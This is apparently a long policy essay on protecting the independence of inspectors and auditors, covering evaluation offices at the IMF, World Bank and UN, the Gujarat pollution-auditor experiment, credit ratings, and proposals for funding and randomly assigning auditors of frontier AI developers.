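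Experienced international staff can help to write these rules. In *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen found that staff of existing bodies had helped to design 65% of a random sample of intergovernmental organisations. States need the staff's expertise and may give them a lot of freedom even when the two sides disagree. In 1993 donor governments wanted one new organisation to take over the AIDS work of six agencies. The agencies opposed the idea, but the governments let them design the new body, UNAIDS. The agencies gave themselves permanent seats on its board and reserved five more for civil society groups, against a longstanding UN norm. When states created the International Energy Agency, OECD staff won their secretary-general the right to nominate the new agency's head.

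Both arrangements give people other than governments a say in how the new body is run. But Johnson and Urpelainen studied how much freedom designers get from states, and did not test whether the resulting organisations act more independently. The designers also protected their own employers' interests. Former inspectors are worth consulting on a new inspectorate's charter, provided they do not use it to reserve a role for their old organisation.

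### A specimen clause and how to evade it

The following clause would suit Alder, the invented international dam inspectorate.

1. Five outside institutions, which this charter names, each choose one member of a selection panel. The panel advertises the post of director and puts forward three candidates in order of merit.
2. The member states elect one of the three by secret ballot, with a majority of all members. If they have elected nobody 60 days before the post falls vacant, the panel's first choice takes office.
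3. The director serves one term of seven years and cannot serve another.
4. The director and staff take no instructions from any government, funder or dam operator. The member states promise not to give any, or to influence them in other ways.
5. The member states may remove the director only for serious misconduct, inability to do the job or persistent failure to do it. Three independent judges must first hear the director and find the case proven. Two-thirds of all member states must then vote for removal. Disagreement with a finding is not a ground.
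6. The director may appeal to a named tribunal, and stays in office on full pay until it rules, unless the judges order a suspension.
7. The director hires all staff by open competition. Secondees make up at most 5% of the staff, draw their pay from Alder's general budget and do not work on reports about the state that lent them.
8. For three years after leaving, the director and senior inspectors may not work for a member government, a funder or a dam operator. Alder pays them half their salary for the first year.
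9. The director and staff are immune from legal process for their official words and acts. The three judges can lift this immunity.

Bias is the hardest ground for dismissal to draft, because if the member states could dismiss a director over a finding they considered biased, every unwelcome report would put her job at risk. Under the removal clause, a series of findings that failed independent re-checks would count as persistent failure to do the job, but one disputed finding would not.

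A determined government could still get around much of this. It could put pressure on the five institutions that choose the panel, particularly any that depend on it for money. It could file repeated misconduct complaints to keep the director busy defending herself. It could offer her husband a job, or offer her one that starts on the first day of the fourth year. It could pay "consultants" to do the work of secondees, so the 5% limit should count anyone a state pays, whatever their title. It could also persuade other members to cut the inspection budget, so that the director is secure in her post but has nobody to send to inspect a dam.

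The member states could also abolish Alder and give its duties to a new inspectorate with a different director. No staffing clause can rule this out, because states that delegate a task can take it back. The charter can at least slow them down by requiring a vote of two-thirds of all members and a year's notice, and it can let the director publish every finished report during that year.

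## Protecting evaluation offices inside the organisations they judge

International organisations usually have internal offices that review their work. Evaluation offices examine whether programmes worked, and internal audit offices check how the organisation spends money and manages risk. The usual protection is to have these offices report to the member states rather than the chief executive. But the managers under review often still control the documents evaluators need, the jobs they may want next, and sometimes the offices' funding.

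### Four offices and their rules

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) reviews the Fund's policies and lending. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) evaluates projects and country programmes, and checks the ratings that Bank staff give their own work. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits, evaluates and investigates the Secretariat, peacekeeping missions and some other UN bodies. The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) is separate from the 28 UN organisations it reviews, but they share its costs. Its reports supplied the data for the study of slack.

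An evaluation office can be called independent and still answer to management. According to an IMF Independent Evaluation Office history, a staff task force recommended an "independent" office in 1993, whose director the Fund's managing director would appoint and hold accountable. The Fund did not create the office until 2000, and the Fund's Executive Board, which represents the member states, now appoints the director.

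The rules below come mainly from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terms of Reference*, the *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016) and the statute of the Joint Inspection Unit. Those for OIOS come mainly from *United Nations* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress.

| | IEO (IMF) | IEG (World Bank) | OIOS (UN) | JIU (UN system) |
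|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Executive Board, for one six-year term | Executive Board | Secretary-General with the General Assembly's agreement, for one five-year term | General Assembly appoints up to 11 inspectors for five years, renewable once; they elect a chair each year |
| Who can remove the head | Board, at any time | Board | Secretary-General, for cause and with the Assembly's approval | Assembly can remove an inspector if all the others agree |
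| Who sets the budget | Director proposes, Board approves | Board | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly approves; some audited bodies negotiate fees | Secretary-General proposes after consulting the heads of the inspected organisations; Assembly approves |
| Who picks the topics | Director, after consultation | IEG proposes, Board endorses | OIOS, but separately run bodies must consent | Inspectors, after hearing suggestions |
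| Who may edit the report | Only the IEO; management adds comments | Only IEG; management adds a response | Only OIOS; managers comment | Only the inspectors, who sign it |
| Must it be published | Yes, unless the Board objects in exceptional circumstances | Normally | Any member state can ask for a report | Executive heads must send reports to member states, but may keep notes and confidential letters to themselves |

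The IMF's rules protect the text of an evaluation better than they protect its author. Nobody outside the Fund's evaluation office may draft an evaluation, but the Board can dismiss the office's director without giving a reason. The director can't take a regular staff job at the Fund afterwards, but other evaluators can. Those hired from outside may apply to the Fund after three years in the office, and those who came from the Fund can normally go back to an equivalent post within six years. This right to return gives evaluators some security, because their old departments must take them back, but the people they have criticised may then decide their next promotion.

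JIU inspectors are harder to dismiss, but an inspector who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy governments. The Unit also has little control over its resources. The Secretary-General appoints its staff, and the heads of the organisations it inspects can comment on its budget. According to UNEG's *Joint Inspection Unit (Observer)*, a profile by the UN's network of evaluators, the Unit cannot send its own budget proposal directly to member states.

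The boards of the IMF and the World Bank set their evaluation offices' budgets, which keeps management at a distance but does not guarantee generous funding. The Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) put the IEO's budget at 0.5% of the Fund's, compared with 1.2% of the Bank's for its Independent Evaluation Group. The IEO's budget has been flat in real terms since 2010, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A steady budget is good protection against punishment, but a board that preferred a weak evaluator could also keep the office small for years without making a cut that looked like retaliation.

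### Auditors who needed the auditee's permission

OIOS had the most awkward funding of the four. In 2006–07 it expected about $31 million from the UN's regular budget and $54 million from 12 other sources, and it could not move posts or money between the regular budget and the other sources. One audit section could run out of travel funds while another in the same division had some to spare. OIOS officials told GAO that it took several years of repeated requests to move 11 investigators' posts from New York to Vienna.

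More seriously, some auditees could refuse to pay. Many UN funds and programmes have their own managers and governing bodies, and before OIOS could examine one, it had to get permission from its head and negotiate a price. In May 2001 the office running the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq turned down a request for two resident investigators. Inquiries later found that people had misused billions of dollars in the programme. Two investigators might not have stopped this, but the programme's managers should not have made that decision.

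Some bodies disputed OIOS's charges after it had done the work. At the time of GAO's review, they were contesting 40% of the $2 million that OIOS had charged for completed investigations. Fewer than half had paid in full since 2001, and those that did not pay faced no consequences.

GAO calculated that 63% of OIOS's money for 2006–07 came from outside the regular budget, which makes its dependence on auditees look worse than it was. About three quarters of that outside money was for peacekeeping, which member states finance largely through assessed contributions. GAO's *UN Internal Oversight* (2011) lists peacekeeping separately, as does the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025). Their figures give these approximate shares:

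| Period | Total | Regular budget | Peacekeeping and other assessed money | Extrabudgetary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | $18.6m | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| 2006–07 | $81.1m | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| 2010–11 | $105.5m | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| 2026 alone, as first proposed | $75.8m | 35% | 46% | 20% |

The share in the last column, which includes the fees that OIOS negotiates with auditees, has doubled since GAO's first report. A body that provides only 1% of OIOS's income can still block an audit of itself.

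The main reform was the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which began work in 2008. It compares the budget OIOS requests with the one the Secretary-General proposes, and advises the General Assembly directly. It has sometimes told the Assembly that OIOS had enough money or too much, which makes its support more credible when it thinks OIOS needs more.

The committee cannot do the same for the separately run bodies. The Assembly reaffirmed their right to choose their own oversight in 2003, and UN lawyers concluded in 2011 that OIOS needs their consent. An outside review found that the negotiated fees did not meet professional standards for auditors' independence. OIOS officials replied that the limits had not impeded their audits, because they had become better at focusing on the biggest risks. But they also named six small bodies, including the training institute UNITAR, that had provided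 no money for audits.

In 2005, the head of OIOS proposed financing the office from a single fund worth a fixed percentage of the UN budget. The 2026 budget still has all three kinds of funding.

Control over senior appointments caused a separate dispute. OIOS needed the Secretary-General's approval to fill director posts, and a previous head of the office would not accept his procedure. Two of the three divisions went without a permanent director for more than a year, one of them for five years. Her successor filled both posts in 2011 using the same procedure and said it was not overly restrictive. That may be true, but the procedure had allowed the Secretary-General, who heads the organisation OIOS audits, to leave director posts in the office vacant.

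In October 2025 the Independent Audit Advisory Committee reviewed a plan to cut 41 of OIOS's 264 posts as part of UN80, a savings drive across the organisation. OIOS would lose 17% of its regular-budget posts. The proposed cut for the whole regular budget was 18.8%, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*, so the plan does not seem to single out OIOS. The committee did not object, but it warned that OIOS might need more resources later.

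The cuts come as complaints are rising. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026) reports that OIOS received a record 2,051 cases in 2025, up from 1,765 in 2023, and expects investigations to take longer. OIOS has also decided to postpone planned audits of some functions that UN80 is restructuring, to give managers space to carry out the reform. The committee cautioned that new risks may arise in those functions in the meantime. The postponement is a questionable concession for an auditor, because controls are more likely to fail when people are changing jobs and departments are merging.

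### Who can influence an evaluation

Much of the worry about international evaluators concerns powerful governments. Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019), in *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, compared governments' potential influence with that of the organisations' own administrations. They looked at four resources in 24 UN organisations, each of which matters most at a different point in an evaluation:

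- Agenda-setting powers determine what the evaluators examine.
- Staff and budgets determine how thoroughly they can do it.
- Access to the evaluators gives someone a chance to influence them during the work.
- Access to the results gives someone time to prepare a response or limit the damage.

In almost two thirds of the organisations, the administration had more potential influence than the member states. A designer who protects an evaluation office only from governments may therefore leave it exposed to the organisation's own managers. A United Nations review of oversight found the same weakness in internal audit, with audit units at some UN bodies not fully independent of management in their budgets, planning or reporting.

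Eckhard and Jankauskas measured the potential to influence evaluations, and a manager who has it may not use it. In a later overview, they call for more research on whether such politics affect the evaluations themselves. Their comparison is more useful for identifying where to look for pressure than for proving that most UN evaluations are biased.

### How the World Bank changed its own ranking

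The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows what can happen when people who judge governments work under ordinary management. The annual report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised good results and complained about bad ones. Its staff worked in the Bank's research department and had none of IEG's protections.

In 2017 the team finished the 2018 edition, in which China was due to fall seven places to 85th. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the country's ranking, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The team then reopened China's data on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes. The published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before.

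The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reported to the Bank's board in September 2021. It found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed the team, apparently at his direction, to change its method in ways that would help China. It also found that the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers had pressed for changes to particular figures. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her. After a review, the IMF's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role.

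The investigators found a second case in the 2020 edition. Jordan was about to top the list of most improved countries. Under pressure from the same adviser, staff altered the data so that Saudi Arabia came first instead. The Bank was also earning fees from the Saudi government for advice on reform. It abandoned *Doing Business* on the day it released the findings.

Staff told the investigators that they could not refuse an order from the president or the chief executive without risking their jobs. A rule that only the ranking team could change finished data would have helped little by itself, because managers could have told the team to change it. The team needed secure jobs, a public record of late changes and someone outside management to whom it could report improper requests.

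In 2008 the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) examined the *Doing Business* ranking and urged the team behind it to disclose more about who supplied its data and how corrections affected the results. IEG could criticise the ranking, but it had no power to protect the people who produced it.

### Whether organisations adopt the recommendations

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) publishes unusually detailed figures on whether organisations accept and carry out its recommendations. Organisations accepted 78.8% of those it issued between 2017 and 2024 and said they had carried out 81.2% of the ones they accepted, which means they reported carrying out 64% of all its recommendations (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). That share is 73% for recommendations from 2017 and 30% for those from 2024, mostly because organisations have had less time to act on the newer ones.

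The rates behind these averages vary widely between organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency accepted only 43.7% of the recommendations addressed to it, and the International Telecommunication Union had carried out only 40.3% of those it accepted. The Unit also gives an average rejection rate of 9.3%, although the rate never exceeded 6.5% in any single year, so some of its averages for the different responses are probably in the wrong rows.

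A high adoption rate is weak evidence that an evaluator is doing its job. The organisations report their own progress, and an inspector can raise the rate by recommending things that managers already planned to do. Recommendations to improve efficiency had the highest acceptance rate, 87.7%, and organisations were most likely to carry out those about spreading good practice. Neither kind is likely to threaten anyone's career. Tracking the few recommendations in each report that management resisted would be more informative.

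Support from member states seems to help. The Joint Inspection Unit says that organisations tend to carry out more of its recommendations when governments discuss them and ask for updates. After the Unit's 2019 review of UNAIDS, the UNAIDS board set up a working group to follow up the recommendations and later agreed to create an independent oversight committee, UN Today reports. The evidence is only the Unit's own view and one favourable example, but the effect is plausible because a manager can ignore an inspector more easily than a board that keeps asking questions.

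### Distance, access and influence

Some managers and evaluators argue that an office can be too independent. People inside an organisation know which files exist and whom to ask, and colleagues may tell them things they would hide from an outsider. Managers may also be more willing to learn from someone who understands their work. On this view, a completely separate office would criticise without fear, but its reports would contain little new information and go unread.

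Evaluation offices have good reason to recruit some insiders, as the IEO does, but they do not have to answer to management to get access to information. The IEO has a legal right to information from Fund staff, except for material covered by lawyer–client privilege, and it can promise not to identify staff who speak in confidence. JIU inspectors may arrive unannounced, and organisations must show them any document relevant to their work.

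Being inside the organisation does not guarantee an evaluator access either. OIOS is part of the UN Secretariat, yet the Oil-for-Food managers turned its investigators away. In 2016 the IEO reported on the IMF's role in the Greek, Irish and Portuguese crises. It said that Fund staff had prepared many documents outside the normal channels and that it could not find written records on some sensitive matters. The IEO's right to see the files did not help where nobody had kept them. An evaluator's charter should therefore require managers to record important decisions and hand over the records.

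The JIU's experience also suggests that a body outside the agencies can have influence. In 2025 the governing council of the World Meteorological Organization asked the JIU to review the organisation's governance, presumably because it thought an outside view would be useful. The organisation also gave the JIU $65,000 towards the review, to pay for a consultant and travel. The sum is small and the JIU has disclosed it, but the organisation was still helping to fund a review of itself. It would have been better to pay the money into the JIU's general budget before anyone had chosen the topic.

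No study has compared similar offices at different distances from management, so nobody knows how much candour an evaluator loses by moving further away. On present evidence, the safest arrangement is to place the office inside the organisation to give it access, and have a board control its budget and appoint its head. Boards can also protect their own favourite policies, so outsiders should review the office from time to time. The World Bank's board has commissioned such reviews of the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) since 2004, most recently in 2022, according to IEG's *External Reviews*.

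## Deciding who selects and pays an outside auditor

An auditor that the audited company can replace loses future income by reporting bad news, even when its current fee does not depend on the result. A rough estimate of that loss is

(p₁ − p₀) × V

Here p₁ is the chance of keeping the client after a favourable report, p₀ is the chance after an unfavourable one, and V is the future profit from a client that stays. Suppose an audit firm makes $200,000 a year on a client and could keep it for five more years, so V is $1 million. If an unfavourable report lowers the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, issuing an honest one costs the firm $400,000 in expected future profit, twice its profit on this year's audit. A higher fee does not solve the problem by itself, because the firm then has more profit to lose if the client leaves.

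Auditors also have a reason to be accurate, since a firm known for honesty can charge more. But a reputation for leniency attracts clients too, and the auditor cannot know which reputation will pay better. The surest way to remove the cost of honesty is to have somebody other than the auditee choose the auditor, which makes p₁ and p₀ equal.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should select and pay an outside auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

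Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. No auditor could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and one who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

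The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- Selection: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
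- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their particulate readings as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

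The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. 39% of the particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

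Plants under the new system then cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the change in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

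The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits led plants to cut pollution where they risked severe penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

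### Why the package matters

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so their experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that each part depends on the others. If a plant still chooses its auditor, it can shop for a lenient one even when the auditor is paid from a central pool. Higher pay without back-checks gives a dishonest auditor more money to keep or to share with the plant. If the fee is too low to cover the sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor has to skip some of the work.

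Weaker evidence, not from randomised comparisons, suggests that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in addition to assignment. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, while reports from the comparison plants barely changed. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants.

The researchers had raised the pool's money themselves, so the treated plants got free audits for two years. The experiment is therefore evidence for separating auditors from auditees, but it is weaker evidence about a fund that auditees pay into and may want to influence.

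Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. The experiment was too short to show whether plants would eventually find ways to influence the assigned auditors or the people checking them.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat kept the reform's random assignment of auditors, but plants now pay the fixed fee themselves. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Software has assigned auditors since then, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose who audits which plant.

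The regulator did not keep up the back-checks. In 2019 officials were still reading audit reports at their desks instead of sending someone to re-measure the pollution, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. A former official said only that the regulator had adopted the workable suggestions and kept the rest for later.

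The random draw lasted at least into the 2020–21 audit year, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). But in 2022 India's national audit office, the CAG, concluded that Gujarat was not following the court's orders on audits prudently. In every case it examined, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, and the regulator had not raised such failures with them. Without back-checks, there is no good way to know whether audits are still as accurate as they were in the experiment.

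Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court order and no existing body of auditors to build on. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that assign registered auditors to projects at random and make government guidelines on fees binding. The rules also bar auditors from checking companies in which they have a financial interest. However, the rules' list of auditors' duties includes audits that a project's own developer assigns, which could let developers avoid random assignment.

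A designer can expect the same pressure to drop the back-checks. Assigning auditors by software costs almost nothing once the system is running, while back-checks need money and trained people every year and produce evidence that embarrasses auditors. It is safer to fund the back-checks in the same law or contract that creates the draw.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings give some evidence about the effect of payment alone. American rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them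 too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where a conflict of interest would matter most.

The higher ratings could be right, since S&P may have been too harsh before. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite make this less likely as a general explanation. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged packages of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

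Charging the readers again would not work for AI safety audits. These audits are most useful when anyone can read the results, and few people will pay for a report they can get free, so someone else has to pay on the readers' behalf.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

Most outside evaluators of AI models rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. At the start of 2026, they estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had about 15 to 20. METR relies on donations and declines fees for its risk assessments. An evaluator that takes fees could help its readers by publishing what share of its income comes from each developer.

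Governments fund their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far less. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that a draft bill in Congress would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The bill would have publicly funded the body that licenses auditors, but still required each developer to retain its own auditor.

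Funding auditors through donations or taxes will solve only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part for METR, if developers still control access to their models. In the formula above, V can stand for access to future models as well as for profit.

### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. A higher level requires more access and more time and relies less on what the company says about itself.

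| Level | What the auditor does | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mostly from outside | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on systems and company practices, repeats some internal tests and interviews staff | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
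| AAL-3, high | Stays for several years with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitors continuously and inspects sites and hardware, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are rough guesses. Those for the top two levels are especially uncertain because nobody had carried out such an audit when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

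The AAL rules on money become stricter at higher levels. An auditor at AAL-1 must disclose its conflicts of interest, and at AAL-2 it also needs several sources of revenue. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the auditee must pay the auditor. It makes sense to be strictest at the top, because an auditor that spends years inside one company may have few other clients.

But there is a strong case for outside payment at the lower levels too. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so readers depend heavily on their willingness to ask awkward questions. AAL-1 audits are also the cheapest. A fund could pay for ten of them with $3 million to $6 million, very little compared with what developers spend on their models.

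### Comparing the payment models

| Who pays | Who usually selects the auditor | What an unwelcome report puts at risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | The developer | The next contract | Developers can shop for leniency |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator or its donor | Access to the next model | Grants are unpredictable and may be too small |
| State budget | A public agency | The government's goodwill | A new government can cut the money |
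| Compulsory levy | A public or independent body | Little, if no developer has a say | It needs a law, and the industry can lobby over the rate |
| Pooled fund | The fund | The goodwill of the fund's board | Contributors may leave or dominate the board |
| Insurer | The insurer | Little, if the insurer wants accuracy | Insurers bear only part of the cost of a disaster |

Brundage and colleagues do not choose among the alternatives, because there is so little evidence on how each performs, but they wanted progress towards one of them by the end of 2026. Most plans for licensing private verifiers would still let AI developers select and pay their own verifiers, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

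Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than where the money comes from. If a developer pays through a neutral fund but still picks the auditor, an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose its next job. If the developer instead pays a fixed fee directly to an auditor drawn by lot, the developer has much less to offer or withhold. Gujarat has used roughly this arrangement since 2015. No experiment has compared the two arrangements, but these incentives give a designer who can change only one thing good reason to change how auditors are selected.

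### Letting insurers hire the auditors

AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. A developer would have to buy cover for harm its models might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. An auditor hired by the developer loses a client if it is too strict, whereas an insurer that accepts a lenient assessment may have to pay for the resulting accident. The developer could still shop around for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that kept underestimating risks would lose money.

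Having insurers pay for audits works best for accidents that are fairly common and that courts can trace to a particular developer. It works badly for rare disasters, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of its policy. Suppose an audit would cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would be worth $500 million a year to society, but only $5 million a year to an insurer whose policy covers $1 billion. If the audit cost $6 million, the insurer would be commercially right to refuse to pay for it.

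Insurers may also lack the information to price the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took around 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not built ways to verify their customers' security. CSIS is mainly discussing businesses that use AI. A developer knows much more about its own models than those businesses do, but its insurer would need access to that knowledge. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that insurers cannot reward safer behaviour without good risk models.

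Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anything safer, for example by excluding the worst risks from the policy or fighting claims in court. An article published by the Institute for Law & AI raises this possibility, along with the danger that verification will turn into box-ticking. Its author concedes these problems despite having a commercial interest in the idea, as an employee of a company that helps insurers price AI risks.

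The state could take on the risks that private insurers cannot carry. Trout (2024) proposes that developers above a computing threshold pay a compulsory fee for each training run to a government insurance programme. The fee would rise with the risk, which independent experts would help to model. The programme would pay auditors, and no single developer could leave it. However, officials would have to put a price on disasters that have never happened, which insurers already find difficult.

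Insurers are therefore useful as a second buyer of audits but should not be the only one. A law that requires insurance should still set a minimum level of audit, so that insurers cannot save money by skipping audits.

### Working out a pooled fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. At the time, they expected each company to contribute $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

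Spending has since grown a great deal. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That makes as much as $740 billion, though some of it has nothing to do with general-purpose AI. The number of audits the fund could buy is

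N = (1 − a) × r × s × K / c

Here K is the companies' capital spending, s is the share of it that counts, r is the contribution rate, a is the share of the fund spent on administration, and c is the cost of one audit. The table uses 10% for a, $1 million for an AAL-2 audit (the bottom of the estimated range), and an assumed $5 million for a year of AAL-3 auditing.

| Share of spending that counts | Fund raises | AAL-2 audits | Or years of AAL-3 auditing | Fund without Amazon | Years of AAL-3 auditing without Amazon |
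|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $370m | 333 | 66 | $260m | 46 |
| 50% | $185m | 166 | 33 | $130m | 23 |
| 10% | $37m | 33 | 6 | $26m | 4 |

Even the smallest fund could pay for one AAL-3 audit at each of the four companies, with money left over. The largest would have far more income than it could sensibly spend, because there are too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so the largest fund would have around $1 million for each of them. It could begin with a lower rate and spend some of the income on training more auditors.

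Capital spending is also the wrong basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the fund would charge data centre owners and largely miss the developers that need auditing. It would be fairer to charge developers a percentage of what they spend on computing for general-purpose models, whether they own or rent the machines.

If Amazon left, the fund would lose 30% of its income. The other three could make up the difference by raising their rate from 0.05% to about 0.07%, which they could easily afford. The bigger problem is that Amazon could go back to choosing its own auditor, or have none. A company is most likely to leave just after a bad report, so any member of a voluntary fund can pressure the auditors by threatening to leave.

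Spreading the cost more evenly cannot remove this threat, because with four members at least one must pay a quarter or more of the total. The law should require membership. If that is politically impossible, the founding contract should require any company that leaves to keep paying contributions and accepting audits for another two years.

The members could also weaken the fund without leaving it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founders and provide the initial funding. Because all the developers would prefer lenient auditors, they should have no vote on who audits whom, what the fee is, or who sits on the board. They can reasonably advise the fund on security and on whether a test is technically sound.

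### Assigning auditors in a small market

Random assignment of auditors does not need a large market, so it could work even for AI, where only a handful of organisations may be able to test a model's knowledge of biology, for example. If three auditors are qualified, each can expect a third of the work whatever it reports, so it cannot win more work by being lenient.

An AI auditor needs time to learn how a company operates, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where such start-up costs are high. Assignments of two or three years would be reasonable for AAL-2. Few organisations can cover biology, computer security and corporate governance equally well, so the fund could draw a lead auditor, who would hire specialists from an approved list.

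Developers will want to reject some auditors, sometimes for good reason. An auditor may also advise a competitor, for example, or store confidential files carelessly. The developer should have to give a reason, and the fund should decide whether it is good enough. If a developer could reject one auditor in five without explanation, it would probably reject the toughest, and the others would see that being tough could lose them work.

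A flat fee stops the developer from rewarding a favorable verdict, but it also means that an auditor who finds something suspicious has to investigate at its own expense. The fund should keep a reserve for such cases and release money when the auditor can show why more work is needed. The developer should not be able to refuse the extra work or reject its assigned auditor. If it could reject auditors, it would still be choosing who audits it.

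## Limiting conflicts of interest when the audited company pays

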